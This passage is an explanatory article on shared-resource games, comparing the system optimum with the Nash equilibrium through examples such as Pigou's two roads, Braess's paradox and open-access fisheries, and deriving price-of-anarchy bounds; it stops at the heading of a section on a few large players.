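# System optimum and Nash equilibrium in shared-resource games: efficiency, inequality and the price of anarchy

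## What are the system optimum and the Nash equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a shared-resource game, several players draw on a common resource, and each player's use changes what the others get from it. Examples include commuters on a motorway, boats on a fishing ground and computers sending data over one cable. The system optimum, which economists also call the utilitarian optimum, is the allocation with the largest total benefit, or the smallest total cost, across all players. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The two sometimes coincide, but often players who each choose sensibly get less in total than they could have from the same resource.

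### Players, resources and costs

Much of the theory uses a model called the congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources, such as stretches of road. Each player's options are single resources or bundles of them, such as the roads that make up a route. Each resource has a latency, the time or cost of using it, which rises with the number of users. A player's cost is the sum of the latencies of the resources it picks, so players affect one another only through the number using each resource. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that, with a finite number of players of equal size, there is always at least one equilibrium in which every player chooses one option with certainty.

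*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) studies a communication network in which each agent sends some traffic over one of several identical parallel links, and everyone on a link suffers a delay equal to the total traffic on it. With two links and two agents who each send one unit of traffic, each agent waits 1 unit of time if they use different links. Neither wants to move, since moving would double its delay, so this is an equilibrium, and it is also the optimum. Game theorists also allow players to choose at random. If each agent picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, because the other's traffic is equally likely to be on either link. This too is a Nash equilibrium, but the agents collide half the time, so each has an expected delay of 1.5 units. A game can therefore have several equilibria with different totals, and anyone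 comparing equilibrium with the optimum has to say which equilibrium they mean.

The equilibrium and the optimum also require different information. Checking for an equilibrium only requires comparing each player's cost with the cost the same player would face elsewhere. To find the optimum, the planner has to add up different players' costs, which assumes that the costs share a unit and that a unit counts the same for everyone. On a road the unit is usually time, so an hour counts the same for a surgeon as for a tourist. In a fishery it is usually money, so a pound counts the same for a poor crew as for a rich one. These are assumptions about value, which traffic data cannot confirm.

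The planner also doesn't have to minimize a sum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduce the problem with the sum of all delays but measure the system's performance by the load on the busiest link. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) keeps the usual optimum, the one with the smallest total travel time, but compares it with the equilibrium by a "congestion ratio" that captures worst-case congestion. That ratio can fall below 1, which means that the optimum can be more congested than the equilibrium by that measure, because it is only guaranteed to be best by total travel time.

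### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from one town to another. The first is wide and slow and always takes 1 hour. The second is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so the trip takes a few minutes when the road is nearly empty and an hour when everyone is on it.

At the Nash equilibrium, all the drivers take the second road. While anyone is still on the first road, x is below 1 and the second road is quicker, so that driver gains by switching. Once everyone has switched, every journey takes 1 hour, and nobody gains by going back, because the first road also takes an hour.

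Now let a planner divide the traffic. A fraction x of the drivers spend x hours each and the remaining 1 − x spend 1 hour each, so the average journey takes

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 hours.

The slope of this expression is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2, so at the optimum half the drivers take each road. Those on the second road arrive after 1/2 hour and those on the first after 1 hour, for an average of 3/4 hour. With 1,000 drivers, the equilibrium takes 1,000 hours of driving in total and the optimum takes 750. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the optimum, which is 4/3 in this game.

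No driver travels longer at the optimum than at the equilibrium. Drivers on the first road take an hour in both cases, so all of the gain goes to the other drivers. The optimum is not stable on its own, because any driver on the first road could switch roads and save almost half an hour.

The example also shows how much the optimum depends on adding up journey times. If the planner cares only about the longest journey, every division of the traffic ties, because the longest journey is always 1 hour, whether someone takes the first road or everyone takes the second. The equilibrium is then as good as the optimum. Suppose instead that the planner adds up the drivers' losses, and an hour of travel is twice as bad for half of the drivers as for the other half. The equilibrium does not change, because each driver still compares only their own two journey times. The planner still sends half the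 traffic down each road, but now gives the quick road to the drivers for whom an hour is worse. With equal weights, the total does not depend on which drivers make up each half.

### Very many players or a few

Pigou's example treats traffic almost as a fluid, in which each driver is so small that one more or one fewer on a road has no measurable effect. Game theorists call such games nonatomic. They call a game atomic if it has a limited number of players who each have a noticeable effect.

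On a road network with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic, the Nash equilibrium is called the user equilibrium. In this equilibrium, every route in use between two places takes equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. The British traffic researcher John Wardrop proposed this condition as one of two criteria for predicting how traffic divides over alternative routes. The other was the system optimum, in which the average journey time is as small as possible.

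Free choice guarantees equal times only when latencies change smoothly. Suppose one road takes half an hour with up to half of the traffic but 2 hours with any more, while another always takes 1 hour. If exactly half of the drivers are on each road, the times are unequal, but nobody wants to move because joining the quicker road would help to jam it. For such cases, *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (2025) uses a more careful definition that compares a driver's present time with the time on the other road just after a small amount of traffic has moved there. Such an equilibrium always exists when latencies never fall as traffic grows and take the lower value at any jump.

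With few players, the outcome can be quite different. If only two drivers use Pigou's roads, the second road takes half an hour with one of them on it and an hour with both. If both take it, neither gains by leaving. If they split up, the driver on the first road doesn't gain by switching either, because his arrival would slow the second road to an hour. So there are two equilibria without randomising, with total driving times of 2 hours and 1.5 hours, and the 1.5-hour one is the optimum. With many drivers, even the better equilibrium is far from the optimum. With 1,000, there are still two equilibria, but the better one has 999 drivers on the second road and a total of about 999 hours, against an optimum of 750.

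A player can also be large and divisible, such as a haulage company that can split its lorries between the two roads. Suppose two companies each own half of the traffic. If one company sends an amount y down the second road and the other sends z, the first company's total time is y(y + z) + (1/2 − y), which is smallest when 2y + z = 1. By symmetry each sends 1/3, so two thirds of all lorries use the second road and the average journey takes 7/9 of an hour, or about 47 minutes. This is between the 45 minutes of the optimum and the 60 minutes that result when many small players each choose their own road, because each company takes account of the delay that its own lorries cause one another. A single company that owned all the lorries would choose the optimum. On more complicated networks, though, a few large players can do worse than many small ones.

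### Costs and benefits

Writers on traffic usually count costs, while writers on fisheries usually count benefits, and this choice changes the ratio between the optimum and the equilibrium. Suppose that reaching the other town is worth 1 hour and 15 minutes of travel to each of Pigou's drivers. Each driver then has a net benefit of 15 minutes at the equilibrium, and the average driver has a net benefit of 30 minutes at the optimum. The loss at the equilibrium is 15 minutes by either measure, but the ratio is 2 when we count benefits and 4/3 when we count costs.

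The fishery model of the Canadian economist Scott Gordon makes the same point more sharply. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, set out its equations. The fish population is P = a − bL, where a is its maximum size and L is the catch. The catch is L = cEP, so it grows with the fishing effort E and with the number of fish. Effort costs q per unit, and the fishers' profit is the value of the catch, here simply L, minus qE. The letters a, b, c and q stand for fixed numbers. Combining the first two equations gives

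L = acE / (1 + bcE),

so each extra unit of effort adds less to the catch than the one before.

For illustration, let ac = 4q, so that the first bit of effort on an untouched stock lands fish worth four times its cost. If anyone may fish, boats keep coming until the average catch per unit of effort is worth only q. This happens when 1 + bcE = 4, so E = 3/(bc) and the profit is zero. A planner who wants the largest profit stops when the last unit of effort adds q to the value of the catch, which happens when (1 + bcE)² = 4, so E = 1/(bc). Compared with the equilibrium, the planner uses a third of the effort and lands two thirds of the fish, and the profit equals the total cost of fishing. The ratio of optimum to equilibrium profit is infinite because the equilibrium profit is zero, although the loss is finite.

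Two thirds of the boats now stay in harbour. In the model their crews lose nothing, since fishing had earned them no more than it cost. The total profit is the same whether the remaining boats keep it all or share it with those crews.

### Where the ideas came from

Pigou's own version had no numbers. According to McDonald (2013), *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, he introduced the two roads, with carts on them, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920 to illustrate a general claim about industries with rising costs. The claim was wrong. The economist Frank Knight showed what was wrong with the example in 1924, and Pigou dropped it from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s for the purpose now generally attributed to Pigou. Wardrop published his two criteria in 1952. He thought the first was likely in practice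 and the second was the most efficient, though the second did only slightly better in his one worked example, which had three hypothetical routes. Two years later Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that what people called overexploitation of the sea was a sign that its resources, as common property, yield no economic rent, meaning no surplus above the cost of fishing. The biologist Garrett Hardin brought the idea to a wide public in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from his 1968 article in *Science*. His herdsman keeps adding cattle to an open pasture because he gets the whole gain from each animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Hardin credited the scenario to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, did not mention Gordon or the economist Anthony Scott, who had made the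 argument in the 1950s. In 1999 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, two computer scientists with the internet in mind, presented the first version of their paper. They proposed dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by that of the optimum, and called the result the "coordination ratio". Earlier work had looked at the best equilibrium, which players may need some coordination to reach. The term "price of anarchy" came into use a couple of years later and became the usual name for the ratio.

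Comparing the system optimum with the Nash equilibrium raises the question of how much the players lose in total when each chooses for itself. It also raises the question of who bears the burden of avoiding that loss, such as which drivers take the slow road or which boats stay in harbour, and whether they are compensated.

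## Why do self-interested players miss the optimum?

A driver choosing between two roads compares how long each would take, but ignores the delay their car adds for everyone else, because other people bear it. A planner who wants to minimize total travel time has to count that delay too, and so sends some drivers down a road they would not choose.

### What one more driver costs

Suppose x drivers use a road with latency ℓ(x). Together they spend x · ℓ(x) hours on it. One more driver adds about

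ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

to that total, where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the latency, the time that each extra car adds to every trip. This sum is the marginal cost. The part ℓ(x) is the newcomer's own travel time, and the part x · ℓ′(x) is the externality, the delay that the newcomer causes the drivers already there.

The delay a driver causes each of the others may be too small to notice. Suppose 2,000 cars use a motorway, the trip takes 30 minutes, and each additional car slows every trip by half a second. A newcomer then delays the others by a total of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. If an empty back road takes 40 minutes, the newcomer saves 10 minutes by taking the motorway, but the drivers as a group lose almost 7. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) write in *Transportation Network Analysis* that, in the usual equilibrium model, drivers switch routes to save a minute even if the switch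 adds an hour to total travel time.

At the optimum, every route in use between two places has the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. Otherwise the planner could reduce the total cost by moving a few drivers to the route with the lower marginal cost. The condition for a user equilibrium is the same, with latency in place of marginal cost. The optimum is therefore the equilibrium of a different game, in which each driver bears the full marginal cost of the trip. Roughgarden and Tardos (2002), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, trace this result to work by Martin Beckmann and colleagues in 1956 and by Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow in 1969. On Pigou's narrow road, where the latency is x, the marginal cost is 2x. At the optimum, half the drivers are on each road, and this marginal cost equals the wide road's constant 1 hour. A toll equal to the externality would make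 each driver bear the full marginal cost.

The result requires the total time x · ℓ(x) on each road to be convex, meaning that each extra driver adds at least as much to it as the one before. A road that slows sharply at first and then hardly at all can break this condition. The marginal costs may then be equal at a division of traffic that a small shift can't improve but a large one can.

Drivers don't have to be especially selfish to miss the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that a computer network reaches the same equilibrium when its routing protocol sends each message by the quickest path. A player's size matters more than its motive. The two haulage companies on Pigou's roads came closer to the optimum than many small drivers do because each owned half the lorries on the narrow road and so took half of the externality into account.

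### Two minimisation problems

The equilibrium and the optimum solve minimisation problems that differ only in the quantity minimised. In both problems, everyone has to travel, no route can carry negative traffic, and the traffic on a road is the sum of the traffic on the routes that use it.

| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to minimise, summed over all roads | ∫ ℓ(u) du, from 0 to x | x · ℓ(x) |
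| Slope of each road's term | latency, ℓ(x) | marginal cost, ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x) |
| The problem is convex if | no latency falls as traffic grows | x · ℓ(x) is convex on every road |
| On Pigou's roads, with x on the narrow one | x²/2 + (1 − x), smallest at x = 1 | x² + (1 − x), smallest at x = 1/2 |

When a little traffic moves from one route to another, the sum of integrals changes, per unit of traffic moved, by the difference between the two routes' latencies. Moving traffic to a quicker route therefore lowers the sum, so when the sum can't fall any further, no driver can find a quicker route. The integral itself isn't the travel time of any driver or group.

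Roughgarden and Tardos use this problem to prove that all equilibria of a game with very many small drivers have the same total travel time if latencies are continuous and never fall with traffic.

Convexity also makes both problems practical to solve, since a division of traffic that no small shift can improve is the best possible. One standard method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, starts with any division of the traffic, calculates every latency and finds the quickest route between each pair of places. It then shifts traffic toward those routes by the amount that makes the sum of integrals smallest, and repeats the process until further shifts gain almost nothing. Replacing each latency with the marginal cost makes the same program find the optimum. Boyles and colleagues show that, conversely, a program that finds optima will find the equilibrium if each latency is replaced with its average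 over all traffic levels from zero to the present one.

The computer solves Pigou's two-road example in one round. If everyone starts on the wide road, the narrow road is empty and quicker, so the computer moves traffic there. The sum of the integrals of the latencies keeps falling until everyone has moved. If marginal costs replace the latencies, the sum falls only until half have moved.

### When the two agree

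The equilibrium can be optimal even when there is an externality. If every road has latency a · xᵖ, where p is the same for all roads but a may vary, then each road's marginal cost is (p + 1) · a · xᵖ, which is p + 1 times its latency. Multiplying every latency by the same number doesn't change which route is fastest, so the equilibrium is also the optimum.

If two roads have latencies of x and 2x hours, two thirds of the drivers take the first at equilibrium, and both roads take 40 minutes. A planner can't improve on this, even though each driver delays the others by 40 minutes in total, because the driver would cause just as much delay on the other road. On Pigou's roads, however, only drivers on the narrow road delay others. The equilibrium differs from the optimum when the options differ in how much delay they cause other people.

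This also explains a pattern reported in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007). In model networks whose latencies have the form ax + b, the equilibrium is furthest from the optimum when traffic is neither very light nor very heavy. Each road contributes ax² + bx to the total travel time and ax²/2 + bx to the sum of integrals. In very light traffic the b terms dominate, and the two sums are nearly equal. In very heavy traffic the a terms dominate, and the total travel time is nearly twice the sum of integrals. In both cases almost the same division of traffic minimises both sums.

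### When players choose how much to take

So far every driver has had to travel and could choose only the route. Herders and fishers also choose how much of the resource to use, so a single resource is enough to make the equilibrium differ from the optimum. According to *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), the central feature of all common-pool problems is that negative externalities make individually rational decisions differ from socially optimal ones.

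A simple model has n players. Player i uses an amount xᵢ, total use is X, and each unit used is worth a − X, where a is a fixed number. Player i therefore receives

xᵢ(a − X).

If player i uses slightly more, each extra unit brings in a − X, but it also lowers the value of every unit in use by 1, which costs player i an amount xᵢ. The player stops when a − X = xᵢ. Since a − X is the same for everyone, all players use the same amount x, and a − nx = x gives x = a/(n + 1). Total use at the equilibrium is

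X = na/(n + 1).

Each unit is then worth a/(n + 1), so the players together receive na²/(n + 1)².

A planner counts the loss on all X units, and so stops when a − X = X. Optimal use is a/2, however many players there are, and the total benefit is a²/4. Dividing the equilibrium total by the optimal one gives

4n/(n + 1)².

| Players | Total use at equilibrium | Equilibrium payoffs as a share of the optimum |
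|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50a | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67a | 89% |
| 3 | 0.75a | 75% |
| 5 | 0.83a | 56% |
| 10 | 0.91a | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99a | 4% |

Like Hardin's herdsman, each player at the equilibrium bears 1/n of the damage done by an extra unit. With two players, each bears half the damage and the loss is small. With a hundred, each ignores 99% of the damage. As n grows, total use approaches a and the benefit approaches zero, which is Gordon's result for an open fishery. The value of a cancels out of the ratio, so in this model rich and poor pastures lose the same share of their possible benefit.

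A version with two herders and a = 12 shows why an informal agreement is hard to keep. At the optimum, each herder grazes 3 animals worth 6 each and gets 18. If one keeps to 3, the other does best with 4.5 (counting a half-grown animal as half) and gets 20.25, while the first gets 13.5. When both respond in this way, they end up with 4 animals each and a payoff of 16, less than the 18 they would get with 3 each.

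### Braess's paradox

In the commons, the harm comes from overuse. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make the network perform worse. Roughgarden and Tardos give a compact version of his example.

Drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes. The northern route has a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, followed by a wide road that always takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. At the equilibrium, which is also the optimum, half the drivers take each route and everyone's trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

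Now the authorities open a shortcut with zero travel time between the midpoints of the two routes. A driver can take the northern narrow road, cross over, and finish on the southern narrow road, for a trip of 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 hour. Other drivers follow. When everyone has switched, each narrow road takes an hour and every trip takes 2 hours, half an hour longer than before the shortcut opened. Nobody gains by going back to an original route, because a narrow road and a wide one together now also take 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

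The average trip gets longer as more drivers take the shortcut. If a fraction z of the drivers use it and the rest split evenly between the older routes, the shortcut route takes 1 + z hours, each older route takes 1.5 + z/2, and the average is 1.5 + z²/2. The shortcut is quicker for any z below 1, so drivers keep moving to it. Those who switch are better off than before the road opened until half of all drivers have switched. Drivers who stay on the older routes are worse off as soon as anyone switches.

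The planner leaves the shortcut empty because its marginal cost in total travel time is never lower than that of the old routes. Before anyone uses the shortcut, a driver on either old route takes 1.5 hours and adds half an hour to the other drivers' total travel time. On the shortcut route the driver would take 1 hour but add a full hour to the others' total, because the trip uses both narrow roads. The half hour the driver saves by switching equals the extra time the others lose, and once other drivers have switched, the loss is larger than the saving.

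Braess's paradox also occurs in a mechanical device with no players. As Roughgarden and Tardos relate, Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz hung a weight from two springs joined end to end by a short, taut string. A longer, slack string ran from the support to the top of the lower spring, and another from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise. Before the cut, each spring carries the whole weight. Afterwards, the slack strings tighten and the springs hold the weight in parallel, so each carries half. Force corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, and the short string to Braess's shortcut.

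Youn and colleagues looked for such shortcuts on maps of principal roads. For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, with 10,000 vehicles an hour, they closed each of 246 stretches of road in turn and recalculated the equilibrium. Most closures lengthened the journeys, but six shortened them. They found seven such stretches among 217 in London and twelve among 319 in New York. Closing a road can never improve the optimum, because a planner could leave the road empty anyway.

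These results come from a model that calculates travel times with a formula and sends all traffic from one origin to one destination. A different origin and destination could give a different list of roads. The calculations make it plausible that Braess's paradox occurs in real cities, but they are weak grounds for closing any particular street.

### What the players minimise together

The sum of integrals describes traffic that flows like a fluid. Rosenthal had a version for a finite number of players of equal size, and his proof that congestion games have an equilibrium without randomising depends on it. Let ℓ(k) be the latency of a resource with k users. A resource with m users contributes

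ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(m),

and the sum of these contributions over all resources is Rosenthal's potential function.

If players arrive one at a time, the potential is the sum of the latencies they each experience on arrival, leaving out any slowdown caused by later arrivals. The true total instead counts the final latency ℓ(m) for all m users. The difference is the delay that later arrivals cause earlier ones, which players ignore when they choose.

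When a player moves from a resource with m users to one with k, the potential loses the term ℓ(m) and gains the term ℓ(k + 1). These terms are the player's costs before and after the move, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost. The same is true for players who use bundles of resources, such as routes made up of several roads.

Any move that benefits the player making it lowers the potential. A finite game has a finite number of possible outcomes, so at least one has the smallest potential. That outcome is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by moving away from it. If players keep switching one at a time to better options, they must eventually stop, at an equilibrium. The argument doesn't require latencies to rise with use.

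With two drivers on Pigou's roads, the potential is the same at the equilibrium where both take the narrow road (1/2 + 1 = 1.5) and at the better one where they split up (1 + 1/2 = 1.5). In Braess's network, drivers move to the shortcut to reduce their own costs. Together, these moves lower the fluid version of the potential from 1.25 to 1, though no driver is trying to lower it, and raise the average trip from 1.5 hours to 2.

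The commons game has a similar function, which players there push upward because they are pursuing benefits:

aX − (X² + the sum of all xᵢ²)/2.

With one player, the sum of squares is X², so the function equals the total benefit, aX − X². With very many small players, the sum of squares is negligible, so the function is approximately aX − X²/2, which is largest at X = a, where the total benefit is zero.

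Rosenthal's result guarantees that one of these equilibria always exists, but *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) notes that finding one is computationally hard in general. The guarantee can also fail when some players put more load on a resource than others, leaving no equilibrium unless players randomise. Adding the players one at a time suggests why. Suppose that a road's latency is the square of its load, a car counts as 1 and a lorry as 2, and each vehicle's delay on arrival is multiplied by its size. If the car arrives first, the total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. If the lorry arrives first, it is 2 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 17. The total depends on the order, so it no longer defines a potential. With a latency equal to the load, the total is 7 in either order, and straight-line latencies do guarantee an equilibrium for players of unequal size.

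### Why the optimum can be hard to find

When traffic is modelled as a continuous flow, a planner can shift it little by little until total travel time stops falling. With a few large players, the planner can only move a whole player from one option to another. Thirty players with two options each have over a billion combinations, and a combination may still be far from the best even if moving any one player would not improve it.

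Meyers and Schulz (2008), in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*, studied how hard it is to compute the optimum in networks where each player sends one indivisible unit from an origin to a destination. If all players share an origin and a destination, and each extra user adds at least as much to a road's total cost as the one before, a computer can find the optimum in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without the second condition, the problem is NP-hard even if latencies never fall with use, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

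Their proof builds one of those puzzles into a network. The puzzle is to sort a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. The network has a junction for each number and a destination for each group. The total cost stays at a known minimum only if the traffic for each number goes to a single group and every group fills up exactly, so anyone who could find the cheapest routing could solve the puzzle. In networks of this kind with a shared origin and destination, a computer can still find an equilibrium quickly. A planner with full control over the players might therefore know where they would settle by themselves without knowing how to route them at the lowest total cost.

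Even a nearly optimal solution can be hard to find. Meyers and Schulz show that when players have different origins and destinations, it can be NP-hard to tell whether the smallest total cost is zero. A method that guaranteed a cost within any fixed multiple of the optimum would answer that question, because it would have to find a zero-cost solution whenever one existed.

*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) gives finite limits on how closely the optimum can be approximated, assuming that every latency is above zero, never falls with use and gives a convex total cost. If latencies are straight lines, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total cost below twice the optimum. The factor is 5 for polynomial latencies of degree 2 and 15 for degree 3. The paper also gives methods that match these limits. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*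 (2023) extends the hardness result to players of unequal size.

These factors are worst cases, and a planner may face much easier ones. When latency is a straight-line function of load, Paccagnan and Gairing find that the factor depends on how much of a lone user's latency comes from that user's own load. If this share is at most a tenth on every resource, the factor is 1.1. On the road networks researchers commonly use as test cases, one more vehicle adds very little to the travel time on an empty road, so the factor is close to 1.

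## How large can the gap be?

On Pigou's two roads, free choice makes total travel time a third higher than it needs to be. In a commons with a hundred herders, it destroys 96% of the possible benefit. Other games could be worse than these two examples, but for several large classes of shared-resource game, mathematicians have proved a limit on the loss. The limit often holds for any number of players and any layout of the resources.

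### The worst equilibrium and the best

The price of anarchy for a class of games, such as all road networks with straight-line latencies, is the highest ratio of worst-equilibrium cost to optimal cost that any game in the class reaches or approaches. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. With two drivers on Pigou's roads, the price of anarchy is 4/3, and the price of stability is 1 because the better of the two equilibria is the optimum.

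The price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues consider k players who want to connect the same two points. They can use a cable that costs 1 or a cable that costs k, and the users of a cable split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive cable, each pays 1, for a total of k. This is an equilibrium because a player who switched to the cheap cable alone would still pay 1. If everyone uses the cheap cable, each pays 1/k, and this is both an equilibrium and the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore k and the price of stability is 1. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that the best equilibrium is the right benchmark when a network protocol can propose a solution to everyone, since no user has a reason to leave it.

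Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum. Suppose the k players can share one path that costs slightly more than 1, and each also has a private path. The first player's private path costs 1, the second's costs 1/2, the third's 1/3, and so on. The optimum is for everyone to share. But the last player then pays slightly more than 1/k and saves a little by leaving. The shared path now costs the others slightly more than 1/(k − 1) each, so the next player leaves too, and so on until nobody is left. The only equilibrium costs

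1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

which is about 2.9 for ten players and 5.2 for a hundred.

No game of this cost-sharing kind has a higher price of stability, which can be proved with Rosenthal's potential function. A path that costs c and has m users adds c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the potential, which is at least c and at most c times the sum above. If the players start at the optimum and switch one at a time whenever they gain, each switch lowers the potential, so they stop at an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's. That equilibrium's total cost can't exceed its potential, so it can't exceed the optimal cost times the sum. A fairly low-cost equilibrium therefore always exists, but Anshelevich and colleagues also show that finding one is computationally hard.

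With very many small drivers on a road network, all equilibria have the same total travel time, so the two measures are equal.

### Straight-line latencies

If every latency function has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative, total latency at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this first. In *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give a shorter proof based largely on a drawing.

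Let x be the traffic on a road at the equilibrium, and let y be the traffic on the same road at the optimum. Now imagine that every road's latency is frozen at its equilibrium value ℓ(x). Each driver is already on a quickest route at those latencies, so no other division of the same drivers can have a smaller total. Summing over all roads,

sum of x · ℓ(x) ≤ sum of y · ℓ(x).

The left side is the real cost of the equilibrium. The right side is not the real cost of the optimum, because drivers at the optimum would face latencies of ℓ(y). So split each term on the right in two:

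y · ℓ(x) = y · ℓ(y) + y · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)).

The first parts add up to the real cost of the optimum. Each road's second part is its excess, and we still need to show that it is at most a quarter of that road's equilibrium cost, x · ℓ(x).

If y is at least x, the excess is zero or negative, because latencies don't fall with traffic. If y is smaller than x, the excess can be compared with the equilibrium cost on a graph of the road's latency against traffic. The equilibrium cost is a rectangle x wide and ℓ(x) high. The excess is a smaller rectangle in its top left corner, y wide and ℓ(x) − ℓ(y) high, so its lower right corner touches the latency line. This smaller rectangle lies inside the triangle between the latency line, the vertical axis and the top edge of the large rectangle. A rectangle inside a right triangle that shares its right-angled corner covers at most half of it, and this triangle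 covers at most half of the large rectangle. The excess is therefore at most a quarter of x · ℓ(x).

Adding up all the roads gives

equilibrium cost ≤ optimal cost + ¼ · equilibrium cost,

so three quarters of the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

On Pigou's narrow road, x is 1 and y is 1/2, so the excess is 1/2 · (1 − 1/2) = 1/4, a quarter of the road's total travel time of 1 at equilibrium. The bound can't be lower, because this game reaches it. So does Braess's network with the shortcut open, where trips take 2 hours instead of 1.5. The theorem therefore also limits Braess's paradox. With straight-line latencies, closing roads can never cut total travel time by more than a quarter. Roughgarden and Tardos prove the same limit for Cohen and Horowitz's device of strings and springs, where cutting strings can never shorten the distance between the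 weight and its support by more than a quarter.

### Why two roads are enough

The proof only compares each road's equilibrium cost with its excess, so it doesn't depend on the layout of the network. The same argument works for other latencies once we know how large the excess can be. If β is the largest possible excess as a share of a road's equilibrium cost, the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β), so β = 1/4 gives a bound of 4/3.

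A network of two parallel roads always reaches this limit. Take a road and a traffic level x at which the excess does reach the share β. Put a second road beside it that always takes ℓ(x), and let x drivers travel from one end to the other. If they all take the first road, nobody gains by leaving, and the total cost is x · ℓ(x). A planner who leaves only y drivers on the first road gets a total of

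y · ℓ(y) + (x − y) · ℓ(x) = x · ℓ(x) − y · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)).

The planner's saving equals the excess. With the best choice of y, this saving is a share β of the equilibrium cost, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 1/(1 − β).

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that the worst case does not depend on the network's layout, for latencies that satisfy the convexity condition on total cost. Two parallel roads are enough to reach the worst case if constant latencies are allowed; otherwise it may take more parallel roads. Roughgarden attributes every worst case to drivers overcrowding a road that would be useful in moderation. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, teaches the 4/3 bound by similarly reducing every network to one like Pigou's. A town therefore can't guarantee itself a smaller loss by simplifying its street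 plan or by having everyone travel between the same two places, though a particular network may lose far less than the limit.

### Steeper latencies

On real roads, delay rises slowly at first and then sharply. To see the effect, let Pigou's narrow road take xᵖ hours instead of x. At the equilibrium everyone still uses it and every trip still takes an hour. At the optimum the marginal cost (p + 1)xᵖ equals 1, and the average trip takes

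1 − p / (p + 1)^((p+1)/p) hours.

| Power p | Drivers on the narrow road at the optimum | Average trip at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 37 minutes | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 32 minutes | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 17 minutes | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 3 minutes | 18.3 |

Roughgarden showed that these two roads are the worst case for all polynomial latencies of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients. The figure for degree four matters most in practice because, as Correa and colleagues note, transport planners usually model congestion with polynomials of that degree.

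The last row of the table shows why no bound holds for all latencies. When p = 100, the narrow road takes 36 seconds if 95.5% of the drivers use it and an hour if all of them do. By sending the other 4.5% the long way, a planner saves nearly everyone almost an hour. As p grows, the average trip approaches zero at the optimum but stays at an hour at equilibrium.

A different comparison holds for every continuous latency that never falls with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the optimal total for twice as many drivers. In the hundredth-power example, a planner with twice the traffic has to send slightly more than the original number of drivers down the wide road, and their trips alone take longer in total than all trips at the original equilibrium. For straight-line latencies, Correa and colleagues show that a quarter more drivers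 is enough. On Pigou's roads, the planner would put these extra drivers on the wide road, raising the optimal total from 3/4 to 1, which equals the equilibrium total for the original drivers.

In computer networks, delay often comes from queues, and a standard formula for it is 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity of the link. This goes to infinity as the link fills up, so the price of anarchy depends on how close to capacity the network can get. If R is the total traffic and u the capacity of the smallest link, Roughgarden's bound is

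½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R))).

This is 1.21 when total traffic is half of the smallest capacity, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%.

The bounds are lower if part of the latency doesn't depend on congestion. In the drawing, the excess lies entirely above the latency of the empty road, because rerouting drivers can't reduce latency below that level. If the trip on every road takes at least half as long when the road is empty as it does at equilibrium, Correa and colleagues' result halves β. The price of anarchy is then at most 8/7, or about 1.14, for straight-line latencies, and about 1.37 for polynomials of degree four.

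### A few large players

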